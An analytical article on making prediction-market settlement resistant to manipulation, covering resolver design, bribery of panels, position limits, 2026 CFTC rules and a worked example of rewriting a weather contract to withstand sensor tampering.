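When a check fails, whoever decides what to do about it should have no money on the answer. Chen and colleagues propose separating trading from judging, with AI agents collecting the evidence and people ruling on contested interpretations. They note that finance already has something similar in the industry committees that decide whether a default or other "credit event" has occurred for the purposes of credit derivatives.

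Rahman and colleagues compare nine prediction market designs, from the first blockchain proposals to current platforms. Six use votes to settle at least their disputed outcomes, and three, including Kalshi, rely on appointed arbiters. Voting avoids dependence on one company, but it can let people decide outcomes they have bet on.

A ban on betting is easier to enforce against an exchange's known employees than against anonymous token holders. Reputation is a poor substitute for such a ban. Caldarelli describes systems that represented a reporter's reputation with tokens, which the reporter could sell and thieves could steal, so a large balance did not prove that its current owner had been honest.

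Arbiters who have no bets on the outcome can still take bribes. One defence is to draw the panel at random after a dispute begins. If an attacker has bribed six members of a pool of 60, the chance that they hold at least two of three seats is about 2.4%. With a fixed panel of three, two bribes would secure a majority. But a large pool costs more to recruit and train, and its members may rule less consistently.

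Traders should be able to appeal to human reviewers even when every AI resolver agrees, since convincing fake evidence can fool all the resolvers at once. Appeals need a deposit, because otherwise losing traders could delay every payout at no cost to themselves.

If the rules name one thermometer and say nothing about tampering, even an honest panel must either pay out on a reading it believes is false or break its own rules. A broad power to ignore the source would let the panel pick a result after seeing who would lose, as Hyperliquid's validators did when they chose a new price for JELLY. A narrower power would let the panel reject a reading only if the instrument's owner reports interference or the reading fails checks named in advance.

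### Limits on winnings

The other way to discourage an attack is to reduce the potential profit. Prediction markets could do this with position limits, which cap how much one trader can hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures and prediction markets, asked for public comment on position limits, among other subjects, in March, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

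The cap has to apply to the possible payout, because a long-shot bet can win a lot of money on a small stake. A $1,000 limit on stakes would not have affected the $119 bet in Paris, but a limit of 5,000 shares would have limited its payout to $5,000.

A trader with 40 accounts could still collect $200,000, so limits per blockchain address do little without identity checks. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new US rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with a new reporting system from 29 January 2027. That should expose one person with many accounts on an exchange, but not someone who recruits friends or also bets elsewhere.

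Any limit should also count positions that traders take with borrowed money. Nechepurenko's earlier work found that such borrowing increases the incentive to manipulate both prices and outcomes.

Tight limits also restrict honest traders, including those who would have had the most reason to investigate a suspicious outcome.

### The American rules

American law lets a regulated exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The rule applies to platforms that accept American customers, so it doesn't cover everything on Polymarket's overseas site. Exchanges certify their own contracts. Established exchanges have complained that prediction markets exploit this to open new contracts without explicit approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

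On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff set out what they expect from exchanges that want to list bets, and warned that contracts carry a higher risk when one person, such as a referee, or a small group decides the result. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* adds that exchanges should avoid overly broad wording. They should also name their data sources and assess the "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance of such sources", as quoted by InGame.

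The CFTC staff's advice comes closer to addressing corrupted records than the agency's other actions in 2026. An honest assessment of the Paris contract would have stated that one brief reading from one sensor could decide it. But the advice created no new legal obligations, as Akin Gump points out, and the exchange makes the assessment itself.

The CFTC's main new rule, proposed in June, would have the agency decide case by case whether to allow contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity, in place of a blanket ban. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists the factors it would weigh, including the risk of manipulation, misuse of inside information and "settlement integrity deficits". No single factor would be decisive.

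The CFTC approved a final version on 4 December, to take effect 60 days after official publication. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract "involves" one of these activities only if an event in the activity determines the payout. A bet on the capture of a town would presumably involve war, while an ordinary bet on the temperature would not. The temperature bet would still have to meet the general rule against manipulation.

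The June proposal also placed elections, economic statistics and awards outside the special review. Excluding awards seems inconsistent with the staff's March warning, because a small panel of judges often decides them. The CFTC answers that the general rule still applies to awards.

Timing is another weakness. KPMG (2026) noted that under the June proposal, traders could buy and sell a contract before the CFTC decided that it was against the public interest. A daily contract could settle long before any such decision.

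### Bets that one person can decide

The June proposal favoured sports bets on final scores and season-long statistics over those on one person's actions, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). Two cases that the CFTC publicised in February had already provided evidence for this distinction. An American prediction market brought both against its own traders, and Akin Gump reports that they concerned insider trading in contracts that a single individual could influence.

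Refusing all contracts on events that one person controls would remove many useful forecasts, including many about resignations, vetoes and company announcements. Chen and colleagues argue against listing a contract if it gives someone an incentive to cause the event. That test is better than counting the people involved, because a president is unlikely to veto a major law to win $5,000, but a football player might deliberately get a yellow card for that much.

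The risk of corruption also depends on whether one person controls the event or only the record of it. Nobody at the Northbridge water agency controls the weather, but one employee may be able to edit the table of river levels. Using more sources and waiting longer before settling the question can reduce that risk, but neither would help with the yellow card, where one person controls the event itself.

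In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring employment checks for traders in sensitive markets, and Polymarket has adopted controls on abusive trading, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. Employment checks could stop a mapmaker from betting on a market that the map settles, but not a friend the mapmaker had tipped off.

Two of the platforms' other changes, Polymarket's averaged Bitcoin prices and Kalshi's new weather data, can make a single false reading count for less.

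### Do traders punish false information?

Platforms argue that their markets already have a strong defence, because people who know better can easily profit by betting against a falsehood, and they then have a reason to dispute a false outcome. The Satoshi documentary market supports the first part of this argument, since several elaborate fakes barely moved its prices.

The CFTC shares some of this confidence. Its June proposal quotes a Federal Reserve paper's finding that prices in Kalshi's economic markets may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than forecasts based on surveys or traditional derivatives. This finding is evidence that the markets forecast well, but it doesn't show that they resist planted information.

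Critics such as the Democratic strategist Eddie Vale reply that prices often just follow polls and news. A more basic objection is that traders profit by predicting the official outcome, as they seem to have done in the UFO market, so they may buy a false answer if they expect it to win.

The people who know most may also stay out of the market. The documentary's director said he had not traded and had advised his team not to. Rahman and colleagues saw no obvious sign of inside information in the prices, although theory predicts it should appear there. A technician who finds a faulty thermometer may be breaking insider trading rules by betting on that knowledge.

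Disputing a false outcome takes effort that benefits everyone on the same side. If 500 traders each stand to lose $100, they together have $50,000 at stake, but none has much reason to spend a day collecting weather records. Rewarding successful disputers from the losing side's deposit helps, as does having one large trader with more to lose.

AI could strengthen this defence by making such research easier, or weaken it if most traders rely on similar models. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that when many people adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. If a false story fooled a popular model, fewer traders would bet against that story.

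### One weather question, written twice

Suppose an exchange offers a bet with these rules: "Will Northbridge reach 30°C on 14 July? Resolves to Yes if the airport's weather page shows 30°C."

The wording doesn't specify a time zone or whether 29.6°C, which the page might round to 30, would count. It also allows a momentary reading to decide the bet, even if the airport corrects it an hour later. The table shows how the exchange could rewrite the rules.

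| | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The airport's live page | Three stations several kilometres apart, with different operators and no shared data feed |
| Measurement | Any displayed temperature | Each station's highest ten-minute average from midnight to midnight local time, to one decimal place |
| Outcome | "Yes" if the page shows 30°C | "Yes" if the middle of the three values is at least 30.0°C |
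| Timing | As soon as someone proposes an answer | Seven days later, counting corrections that the operators publish with reasons by then |
| Provenance | A screenshot will do | Signed files from each operator, with independent hourly copies |
| Checks | None | Comparison with humidity, wind and other nearby stations before payment |
| Resolver | Anyone, including traders | Exchange staff with no bets, then a randomly drawn panel on appeal |
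| Limits | None | 5,000 shares per verified person, and no bets by the stations' staff |
| Missing data | Not mentioned | If fewer than two stations have valid readings, each share pays its average price on 13 July |

Under the rule in the last row, if data is missing, each share pays its average price from the previous day. If missing data led to an even split instead, each share would pay 50 cents, so someone who had bought "Yes" at half a cent could make 100 times their money by disabling two stations. With the previous day's average, a share that traded at half a cent that day would pay only half a cent. This does not remove the incentive entirely, because a trader whose shares have lost value during the day would still gain from an outage.

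Suppose the true highs are 28.6°C at the airport, 28.9°C at the university and 28.2°C at the reservoir, and someone heats the airport sensor to 34°C for 15 minutes. "Yes" wins under the original rules, but under the revised rules the middle value rises only from 28.6°C to 28.9°C, so "No" wins even if nobody notices the tampering.

The answer is harder to protect on a day when the temperature is close to the threshold. If the true highs are 29.8°C at the airport and 30.2°C and 29.9°C at the other two sensors, the middle value is 29.9°C and the answer should be "No". Heating the airport sensor raises the middle value to 30.2°C, which changes the answer to "Yes". The reviewers would probably notice the spike and reject the airport's reading, but the average of the other two is 30.05°C, so the answer would still be "Yes".

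The exchange could cancel the bet whenever a rejected reading might have changed the result, but traders could then sabotage a sensor to escape a loss. On a day when the result is this close, the limit on winnings may be the best remaining protection. Shares would probably cost about 50 cents, so an attacker with one account could make only about $2,500.
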